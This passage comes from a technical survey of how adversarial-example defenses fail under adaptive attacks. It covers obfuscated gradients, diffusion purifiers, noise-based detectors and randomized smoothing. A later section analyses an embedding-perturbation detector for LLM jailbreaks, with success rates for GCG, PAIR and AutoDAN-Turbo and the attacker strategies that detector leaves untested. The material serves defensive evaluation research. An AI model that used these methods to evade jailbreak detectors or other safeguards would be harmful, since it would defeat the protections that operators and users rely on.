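Reparameterization lets the attacker avoid working backward through a long chain of computation. The attacker looks for a function h whose outputs the preprocessor g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The search then adjusts z instead of the pixels and works backward through h instead of g. Defense-GAN, for instance, uses a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. It runs a long optimization to replace each input with the closest picture the generator can produce. The generator's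 own pictures should need no replacement, so the attacker can use the generator as h.

### Nine defenses at one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose papers claimed they could withstand white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the limits that the defenders had chosen.

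| Defense | Problem with its gradients | Test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
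| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The image sets differ in difficulty, and the last defense was tested at only half the usual limit on CIFAR-10, so the rows do not rank the defenses. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a measure for telling attacked images from ordinary ones, not as a defense.

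Thermometer encoding is based on the idea that classifiers are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defenders measured 50% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but only because the encoding had shattered the gradient. BPDA replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp and reduced accuracy to 0%.

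The defenders had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The stronger attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combined model had trained on attacks from the defenders' weaker search, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

The input transformations came from Guo and colleagues and included random cropping, JPEG compression, a coarser scale of brightness levels, and two methods that rebuild parts of the image. The identity stand-in was enough to attack compression and coarser brightness. The two rebuilding methods are random and cannot be differentiated, so the attack on them combined BPDA with EOT. Guo and colleagues' own white-box attacks had failed, which they attributed to the attacker not knowing the random choices.

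PixelDefend uses a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy under attack and considered it impractical to attack the whole system, because the gradients would vanish and the attack would need too much computation. BPDA avoids differentiating through the replacement step, and it reduced accuracy to 9%.

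Defense-GAN is the least clear case. Reparameterization found adversarial examples among the images its generator can produce, with changes only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect version of the defense would leave these images alone, so its accuracy would be 0%. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest generated image and shifts the attacker's image slightly, which breaks the attack. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images. The attack thus failed on the other 55% because the search is imperfect, and the principle behind the defense offers no protection.

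### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at the standard CIFAR-10 limit, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate its developers' claims. In Mądry and colleagues' version, training looks for model weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner part is an attack. For each training image x with correct label y, PGD searches for the change δ that raises the loss L the most. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. Over many rounds, this moves the decision boundaries away from many of the training images.

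This method leaves the input unchanged at test time, so it doesn't assume that attacks break when disturbed. It also doesn't need to keep an attacker's search from working. Gradients remain usable, and attacks on the trained model succeed on more than half of the images. Its developers had also checked for all the symptoms of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list. The 47% is still only an empirical result that a better search could lower. Protection also depends on the kind of change used in training and on the strength of the training attack, as the thermometer model showed.

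### Five signs that a search is failing

Each of the five symptoms is a result that should be impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly:

- **A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** A many-step search can adjust its course after every step, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. Images made to fool a different model reduced the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67%, although its developers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
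- **An attack without any limit on the change fails on some images.** Such an attacker could replace the picture altogether. The Defense-GAN developers' unlimited attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest version and under 5% for the strongest.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.** A search with useful directions should do better than 100,000 or more blind guesses.
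- **A larger limit does not raise the success rate.** The larger limit still allows every change that the smaller one did.

The absence of these signs proves little, because a weak attack can beat random sampling and improve with a larger limit while still missing most adversarial examples.

### Defenders respond

Some researchers responded to the 2018 results by trying to hide gradients better. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) proposed preprocessing each image with an adversarial attack on a separate small model, then classifying the result with a network trained on such images. The preprocessor makes large changes, starts from a random point and takes many steps that have no usable derivative. BPDA could still get past the defense when the preprocessor took one or two steps, but with more than four, its approximation errors accumulated and it found hardly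 any adversarial examples. Xiao and Zheng argued that reparameterization would fail too, since it would need a function that produces adversarial examples without a search. These are good reasons to expect the known methods to fail, but they don't establish that the defended model has fewer adversarial examples.

The share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry still circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, including some designed to detect attacks. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defenses fail. It does show that having run an adaptive attack is, by itself, weak evidence that a defense works. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke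 an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, hid the gradient on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps around and the gradient at one point doesn't show how the loss behaves nearby. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%. For a version with adversarial training, it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, which showed that the defense had ruined the protection adversarial training gives by itself.

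Another defense was a classifier made of three networks and four scoring terms, with random sampling throughout. A few thousand random changes per image were enough to push its accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. The success of random changes is one of the warning signs from 2018. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defenses, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the defenders' own. They concluded that the problem was one of method, since each defense needs an attack fitted to it and nobody can automate that work.

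Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, challenged BPDA's assumption that a preprocessor returns an image close to its input. They pointed out that a preprocessor only has to preserve the classifier's answer. Their defense combined compression with random distortions that move pixels around, and they reported attack success rates below 7% after 10,000 rounds of BPDA with EOT. However, the BPDA they describe treats the preprocessor as the identity, which is the assumption their design breaks. They also tested only attacks that aim for one chosen wrong label. Causing any wrong label is easier, so the 7% may greatly understate the risk.

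### Purifying images with a diffusion model

The most promising preprocessor since then also moves images far from where they started. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step, until a picture emerges. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification, in a method they called DiffPure. It first mixes the input x with Gaussian noise,

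x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and a lower value means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should be strong enough to drown the attacker's changes but too weak to erase what the picture shows. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of attacked and ordinary images become more alike as the noise grows.

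On CIFAR-10, DiffPure correctly classified 70.6% of attacked images, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra training data. On ImageNet, with a tighter limit on the attacker's changes, the figures were 40.9% and 37.9%. DiffPure also did better against unfamiliar attacks. A classifier trained against attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount was 49% accurate against those attacks, but only 5% accurate when the attacker slightly warped the image. DiffPure's accuracy was 70% and 55%.

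*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the difficulty of attacking such a system to vanishing or exploding gradients, randomness and memory use. To compute an exact gradient, the attacker must store the intermediate results of every denoising step, which can exceed a graphics processor's memory. Nie and colleagues combined EOT and AutoAttack with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backward and needs little memory. This was a serious adaptive test, but one of their side experiments should have raised doubts. When they removed the randomness from the denoising, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly.

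Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the adjoint method loses accuracy in practice. They replaced it with a surrogate, a version of the denoising that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the computation fits in memory and the attacker can work backward through it directly. The surrogate serves only to compute gradients, and the attacked images still face the full defense. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with the same limit throughout, the choice of attack made an enormous difference:

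| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.8% |

Another diffusion purifier, which its developers had tested with BPDA, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. BPDA had exposed many defenses in 2018, but it had now become a source of false confidence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers alter images and offers an explanation. JPEG compression and simple blurring change images only slightly, so the identity function is a good stand-in for them when computing gradients. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to ordinary images, so using the identity gives the attack poor directions.

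Lee and Kim also put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues had reported that this combination helps, but under the stronger attack, adding the purifier lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%. Purifiers did better on ImageNet, where DiffPure kept 38.7% accuracy and Lee and Kim's own improved purifier kept 42.2%. The best adversarially trained model in their comparison kept 39.1%. However, the attack ran for only 20 rounds on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

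Attacks that used exact gradients confirmed the lower estimates. For DiffPure with a larger classifier, the original paper claimed 71.3% robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 51.1%. *ADBM* (2024) reduced accuracy to 45.8% with an attack that used the full gradient.

### How much of the protection is real

A purifier that retains 45% is still useful, which raises the question of where its robustness comes from. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that the diffusion model moves attacked images further from the originals instead of restoring them. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the originals rose from about 1.1 before purification to about 3.6 after it. Most of this movement depended on the random noise, which affected the output roughly 170 times as much as differences between nearby inputs did.

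Liu and Wei then fixed the noise, so that the attacker optimized against the same random draw that the test used. Accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%, but that attack used BPDA, and a more accurate gradient might lower accuracy further. With the noise fixed, the purifier shrinks the cloud of slightly changed images around an original to about a quarter of its radius. This compression makes it harder for the attacker's change to move an image across a decision boundary. Liu and Wei found that the amount of compression closely predicts the remaining robustness, which they regard as genuine.

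They attribute the rest to gradient masking. EOT with fresh noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 59.3%, and its attack directions had a correlation of 0.17 with the best directions for a particular draw. Liu and Wei infer that EOT is too weak here. But a real attacker doesn't know the next draw, and fresh random choices are a legitimate secret under Kerckhoffs' principle. If different draws require different changes to the image, perhaps no single change works against most of them, in which case the randomness gives real protection. Knowing the draw can only help an attacker, so with perfect searches, the accuracy against one submission would be at least the fixed-noise figure. How much higher it would be is unsettled.

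That protection depends on the attacker having only one try. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that testing each attacked image once understates the risk when attackers can resubmit it. They also argue that averaging gradients over all draws hampers EOT, and their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, trace the apparent robustness of purification to inaccurate gradients and to tests with a single random purification. They prove that gradient attacks mainly target the diffusion model itself, steering its output toward what the attacker wants. *DiffBreak* reports that the defense fails once tests allow for randomness and resubmission.

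The lowest accuracies come from a different threat model. *DiffBreak* includes an attack that makes broad, smooth changes and judges them by how similar the image looks, without the usual limit on each pixel. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. Such changes resemble natural variation, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. The result undermines the claim that purification defends against unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't contradict the higher accuracies measured under the pixel limit. *TARO* also introduces a purifier that held up much better against the same attack in the paper's own tests.

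All of these numbers are less certain because the attacks require so much computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on a diffusion purifier took about 2,000 hours of processor time, with a trained network as the stand-in for BPDA. A second attack, with gradients through the entire defense, needed two high-end processors for two days and reduced the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, on only 64 images. Defenders usually test on a few hundred images with few random samples. *NADD* (2026) evaluated a new purifier using PGD with 20 EOT samples on 512 images, much like Lee and Kim's evaluation three years earlier.

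### A disputed break

Attackers can also test a defense incorrectly. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that looks at noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It makes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which keeps any single layer from deciding the answer. They reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, without adversarial training. As further evidence, attacks that could change the image without limit produced pictures that resembled the target category, with catlike features when the target was a cat. This suggested that the gradients were meaningful and that the attack's search was working.

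Later in 2024, a team including Carlini and Tramèr reported attacks that brought accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce them and found an error, which he documents in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, which is plainly visible. The attackers acknowledged the mistake.

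The corrected evaluation is *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). The evaluators first tested the original attack by retraining the last layer of the defended model so that every image certainly had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images. They then built a stronger attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left accuracy at 62%, and PGD with 500 steps lowered it to 54%. Searching on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax lowered it to 33%, and EOT to 28%. More steps, more samples and a different loss lowered it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%.

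So the defense did obfuscate gradients, even though its gradients looked meaningful to people. It also retained some robustness, which the faulty attack had hidden. Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a larger version of the model, though he called this result preliminary. He also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of categories, and most people chose the same wrong label as the model. If a change within the limit alters what people see, the original label may no longer be right. Two images and a short list are weak evidence of how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in only some of their attacks. To guard against further errors of their own, they now save the attacked images and use a separate program to test them against the original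 images and the original defense.

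## Detecting an attack by disturbing the input

A defender can also use a disturbance to detect attacks. The system runs the model on the input and again on a disturbed copy, and rejects the input if the two answers differ by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it returns the answer for the original input.

Many of the defenses discussed so far take their answer from the disturbed copy of the input, so the disturbance must be strong enough to restore the right answer on attacked inputs and mild enough to keep ordinary inputs recognizable. For detection, the disturbance only has to change the answer noticeably on attacked inputs, and the model keeps its full accuracy on the ordinary inputs that pass. However, the system gives no answer on the inputs it rejects, and some of those will be ordinary.

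A detector therefore has two important rates. The detection rate is the share of attacks it rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it rejects. Neither means much without the other, since a detector that rejected a random 20% of all inputs would have a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because most inputs are ordinary. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector with an 85% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 59 false alarms for every attack it catches.

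Let f(x) be the model's answer on input x, and let t be the disturbance. If the system answers using the disturbed copy, an attacker needs an input x′ for which f(t(x′)) is wrong. If the system compares its answers on the original and the disturbed copy, the attacker needs f(x′) to be wrong and f(t(x′)) to be close to f(x′). The third premise of the fragility argument is then that no attacker can find a wrong answer as stable as the right answers on ordinary inputs.

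### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) disturbs images by removing detail that the classifier doesn't need. One of its "squeezers" reduces the number of brightness levels, which erases small changes to many pixels. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which erases large changes to a few pixels. The score for each squeezer is the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities before and after squeezing. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when the classifier switches from complete confidence in one category to complete confidence in another. The system compares the highest score with a threshold that about 5% of ordinary images exceed.

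In static tests, where the attacks did not take the detector into account, it caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The tests used up to eleven attack methods, and the detection rates for individual methods fit the geometry of decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the attacks from a family of methods that search for the smallest change that works, but only 21% of those from Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step method, one of the oldest and crudest. That method makes the largest change allowed, which Xu and colleagues suspected was the reason.

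The high threshold also made the detector easier to evade. Squeezing changes the classifier's answers on many ordinary photographs, so the threshold for CIFAR-10 had to be 1.14. If the classifier is certain of the wrong label before squeezing, the attack passes if that label keeps at least 43% of the probability afterward, since 2 × (1 − 0.43) = 1.14.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, included the squeezers in the attacker's search. They evaded individual squeezers on 99 to 100% of images. On CIFAR-10, reducing the brightness levels meant the attack required larger changes, with an average distance from the original of 0.95 instead of 0.21, but they still judged the changes imperceptible. Median smoothing required no increase. They also defeated the combined detector and concluded that combining weak defenses doesn't make a strong one.

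Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on MNIST with a different network and a much stricter threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images, but often by making them hard to recognize. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1%. However, the attack was designed to keep the overall distance small, without a limit on each pixel, so the 1% is a poor guide to what an attack designed for that limit could do. Choosing the brightness cutoff at random reduced the success rate without a pixel limit from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who optimized against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%.

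The detector worked less well on photographs. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks at stronger settings bypassed the combined detector with minimal visible distortion. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, added the detector's score to the attacker's loss and tested the attack on ImageNet, with a generous limit of 0.1 on the change to each pixel value. The detector then scored attacked images as more normal than ordinary ones, catching at most 0.3% of attacks while rejecting 20% of ordinary images.

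### Noise that leaves the label unchanged

Noise can reveal an attack even if the label stays the same. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector from the raw scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. Let z_y be the score of the predicted category and z_i the score of some other category. The test computes

average of (z_i − z_y) over noisy copies, minus (z_i − z_y) on the original image.

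A positive result means that noise narrows the gap between category i and the predicted category. The test adjusts this number for its normal variation on ordinary images, then rejects the image if the adjusted number is too high for any category. On attacked images, the category that gains most is usually the correct one. Its score rarely passes that of the wrong label, so classifying the noisy copy would not work, but the system can guess the right answer by picking the category that gains most.

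Roth and colleagues reported that the test detected 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, with false alarms below 1%. The corrected labels were right on 92% of attacked images. They also tried an attacker who knew of the defense and used EOT with 100 noisy copies per step. Detection fell to 71% on their best network, with 4.5% false alarms, and they concluded that such an attacker could not evade the defense.

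EOT made the wrong label hold up under noise, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that the test also measures how much noise reduces the predicted category's lead over a rival. For an ordinary image, noise might reduce the lead from 10 points to 9, a drop of 1. PGD keeps increasing the loss even after the label is wrong, so an attacked image might have a lead of 40. With EOT, the lead might still be 25 under noise, more than enough to keep the label, but it has dropped by 15. The test rejects this image because the classifier is abnormally confident in the wrong label.

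Tramèr and colleagues therefore gave the attacked image ordinary scores. They picked an unaltered image from another category and searched for a change that would make the classifier's scores for the attacked image match its scores for the unaltered one. With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, this always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because each added test needed a looser threshold to keep false alarms constant. When the attackers applied EOT to the new objective, detection fell to 0%.

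Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed a very similar attack. They crafted adversarial images to match the average scores of ordinary images in the target category, both with and without noise. The detector caught at most 2.2% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. To repair the defense, they trained a small network to recognize these images. It caught 63% of them, but only 1.7% once the attack also targeted the new network. They then alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it for 25 rounds. The final detector caught 83% of the original adversarial images, but only 2.9% of new ones designed against it.

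Hosseini and colleagues explain the failure by noting that a classifier doesn't need any particular response to noise to classify well. The difference between ordinary and attacked images was a side effect of how earlier attacks worked, so new attacks could remove it. They conclude that nobody can use the scores to detect adversarial examples. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from one conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues note that score matching is hard against adversarially trained classifiers and leave open how well the detector would work with one.

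### Two tests that seem to conflict

An attack that survives noise usually lies well past the decision boundary, whereas ordinary images tend to lie close to one. Yu and colleagues tried to exploit this difference by making every image pass two kinds of test:

- **The noise test** adds Gaussian noise and sums the absolute changes in the classifier's probabilities. The sum must be small.
- **The distance test** runs an adversarial attack on the image and counts the steps needed to change its label. The count must also be small. One version of the test aims for a randomly chosen label and another for any different label.

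An attack that stops just past the boundary should fail the noise test, and an attack that goes deep into the wrong region should fail the distance test. Yu and colleagues described the two criteria as mutually exclusive for an attacker. In their own white-box tests on ImageNet, the combined detector caught at least 49% of attacks at a 20% false-alarm rate, and at least 26% at a 10% rate. Each test seemed to compensate for the other's weaknesses. When a PGD attack took large steps, the noise test caught only 7% of the results, but the distance test with a chosen label caught 72%. With small steps, the noise test caught 59% and the distance test 21%.

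But most ordinary images pass both tests, so an image can have both properties. This is possible because images have so many dimensions that nearly all of the noise runs parallel to any one flat boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the boundary is 0.4 away, the noise crosses it in about 3 draws out of 100,000. An attack can instead move straight toward the boundary, and a distance of 0.4 spread evenly over all the values of an ImageNet picture changes each value by only about a quarter of a brightness level.

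This calculation doesn't depend on which side of the boundary has the right label, so an attacked image 0.4 inside the wrong region can have the same two properties. The attacker has to stop at a suitable depth between the shallowest and deepest possible.

Tramèr and colleagues found the right depth with a simple search:

1. Use PGD to make an image that the classifier confidently gets wrong.
2. Draw a straight line from this image back to the original, and try a point halfway along.
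3. If the point passes the noise test but is too far from a boundary, move toward the original.
4. If it is close to a boundary but fails the noise test, move away from the original.
5. Keep halving the interval until a point passes both tests. If a point fails both, start again with a new attacked image.

This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks. The attacks stayed within the limits the defenders had chosen.

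Yu and colleagues' adaptive attack combined four goals in one loss: a wrong label, stability under noise, and closeness to a boundary as measured in two ways. One of the closeness terms stayed high while the stability term improved, and they took this as evidence that the two goals inherently conflict. A badly balanced search can produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues had given extra weight to the wrong label, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it dominated the other goals.

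The distance test also had a flaw in its code. The defenders' version of PGD used the gradient itself instead of only its sign. The gradient can be extremely small when a classifier is confident, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues thought the standard version would probably have made a better detector, but they did not determine how robust it would be.

### Running a counter-attack on the input

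The distance test attacks the input only to measure it. Other defenses use a similar search to alter the input, then classify the result. Xiao and Zheng, for example, turn the input into an adversarial example for a separate small model before classifying it. These counter-attack defenses also rely on attacked images responding differently to a search than ordinary images do, though they don't compare two answers. They are hard to test because an attacker has to work backward through an optimization that the system repeats for every image.

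In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defenses that run an iterative computation on each image. Some use gradient search to alter the image, and others adjust the classifier. All nine were less robust than their papers had reported. One defense that alters the image had a reported accuracy of 79.2% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but the new tests measured 66.6%, the same as the classifier's accuracy without the defense. The successful attack used only the predicted labels, not gradients, so the defense had probably seemed to help because it made gradients less useful.

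Two other defenses that alter the image scored 61.0% and 58.4%, while the classifiers they were meant to protect scored 63.0% and 59.4% alone. The defenses also took 46 and 407 times as long to process an image. Altering an image can undo an attack, but it can also push a correctly classified image across a decision boundary. If the classifier is already robust, the harm can outweigh the benefit.

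Attackers could sometimes avoid the optimization. Croce and colleagues tested a defense that adds a stabilizing layer to an adversarially trained classifier. They attacked the classifier alone and submitted the resulting images to the full system. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% the classifier achieved without the extra layer. The defense's developers had tried the same approach using AutoAttack, but by default AutoAttack returns the original image when it can't fool the classifier, so most of the images in their test were unaltered. A repeat of that test gave an accuracy of 60.9%.

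### Making a language model refuse

*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chat models. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. The detector adds noise to one number in the embedding of either the last token or a randomly chosen one, then checks whether the model refuses to answer. It tries many disturbances and treats the prompt as a jailbreak if any of them produces a refusal. To escape detection, a jailbreak has to withstand every disturbance tried, which is a stricter requirement than in the image detectors that average over noise.

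Lin and colleagues justify this by arguing that successful jailbreaks must be sparse among failed ones, because attackers need many rounds of refinement to find one. Since failures surround each success, a slight change to a successful jailbreak should turn it into a failure. The model will then refuse it, as it refused the plainly harmful request the attacker began with.

How hard jailbreaks are to find depends on the attacker and the model. Against Vicuna, for example, PAIR needed a tiny fraction of the queries GCG did. In Lin and colleagues' own tests, an attack that fills the prompt with example exchanges succeeded on 91 to 98% of requests against the three undefended models. Each success may have taken many rounds, but such high rates give little support to the idea that jailbreaks are rare.

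Successes can be hard to find without being sparse. For example, rounding a classifier's scores makes its adversarial examples much harder to find but hardly any rarer. The number of search rounds depends on both how well the search works and how many successes exist.

It also doesn't follow that sparse attacks are fragile. Sparseness depends on the share of all prompts that succeed, whereas fragility depends on the prompts near each success. A ball with half the radius of another has an eighth of its volume in three dimensions and less than one part in 10³⁰⁰ in a thousand dimensions. Yet a point at the center of the smaller ball can still move half the larger ball's radius in any direction without leaving the smaller one. Successful prompts could likewise be rare overall but occur in large clusters, such as many wordings of one persuasive story. Step-by-step refinement gives some reason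 to expect clusters, since it works best when similar prompts get similar responses.

The experiments provide better support than the argument does. Lin and colleagues took successful jailbreaks from five attack methods and tried noise strengths from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05. For every jailbreak, they found a strength that made the model refuse, and they found none for harmless prompts. But refusals and unaffected answers alternated along the scale, so a disturbance slightly stronger than an effective one might do nothing. The detector has to search for an effective strength because the jailbreaks broke under some disturbance, which is a weaker property than breaking under most.

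The detector shortens its search by using a pattern in the disturbances that work. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, about 90% of the effective disturbances that Lin and colleagues collected moved the embedding closest to one of only three tokens. The detector tries directions toward those tokens first and then random strengths. With 50 attempts, it detected about 90% of attacks. The search stops early only when the model refuses, so a harmless prompt normally uses all the attempts.

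The detector caught these shares of successful jailbreaks on three small open models:

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PAIR | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Random search over a suffix | 88% | 100% | 98% |
| Example exchanges | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 65% | 68% | 52% |

AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, was by far the hardest attack to detect. Fluent language alone doesn't explain this, because the detector caught nearly all of PAIR's prompts, which are also fluent.

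The false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 2% on two standard collections that test general helpfulness and the ability to follow instructions. Neither is designed to test harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a parent's question about household poisons. A search for refusals would be most likely to raise false alarms on such requests, because the model may already be close to refusing them.

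For models whose embeddings the defender can't change, Lin and colleagues find disturbances on an open model and convert them into replacement words. With many replacements per prompt, this method detected 71% of PAIR's jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 83% on Gemini 2.5. For AutoDAN-Turbo, the rates were 56% and 76%. Lin and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for this version, although each extra replacement is another chance for the model to refuse a harmless request.

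Lin and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo against the defended models, so that both attacks could adapt to the detector. PAIR succeeded on at most 4% of requests. AutoDAN-Turbo did better:

| Model | No defense | Attack made without the detector | Attack adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 75% | 26% | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 29% | 30% |

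The detector clearly reduces the success of these attacks, and adapting them to it helped only a little. But both attacks revise their prompts using the system's responses, which don't show which disturbances caused a refusal. Lin and colleagues didn't test a white-box attacker who includes the detector's disturbances in the objective, as the attackers of the image detectors did. Such an attacker would know the few directions that the search tries first. They also didn't adapt the random-search and example-based attacks, which had the highest success rates against the undefended models. They didn't test people who write jailbreaks by hand, or attackers who resubmit a rejected prompt hoping that the random part of the search will miss it. An informed attacker could therefore achieve at least the 17 to 33% in the last column.

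## Randomized smoothing and what its guarantee rests on

A defense that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one. Randomized smoothing also disturbs the input, but it has a proof that covers attacks nobody has tried. The system makes many noisy copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out how much an attacker must alter the image before that answer can change in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Others had already proved weaker guarantees for the same method.

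### From a vote to a certified radius

Let f be the ordinary classifier, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Suppose that f chooses category A for a share p of all possible noisy copies of an image, and that p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then answers A for every image closer to the original than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, for example, because 97.7% of a bell curve lies below two standard deviations above its center. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. R is the certified radius. (The full formula also uses the share of the runner-up category. This simpler version treats all the other categories as a single rival.)

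With noise of 0.25 and a share of 0.977, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The proof also shows that A's share after an attack of size s is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). Here, A keeps at least 84% of the vote against an attack of size 0.25 and at least 66% against one of size 0.4. The minimum falls to 50% at size 0.5, where the guarantee ends.

### Why no attack can do better

The noisy copies of the original image form a cloud around it, and the noisy copies of the attacked image form a second cloud whose center is a distance s away. In the example, f is wrong on 2.3% of the first cloud. The proof uses that rate to bound how often f could be wrong on the second.

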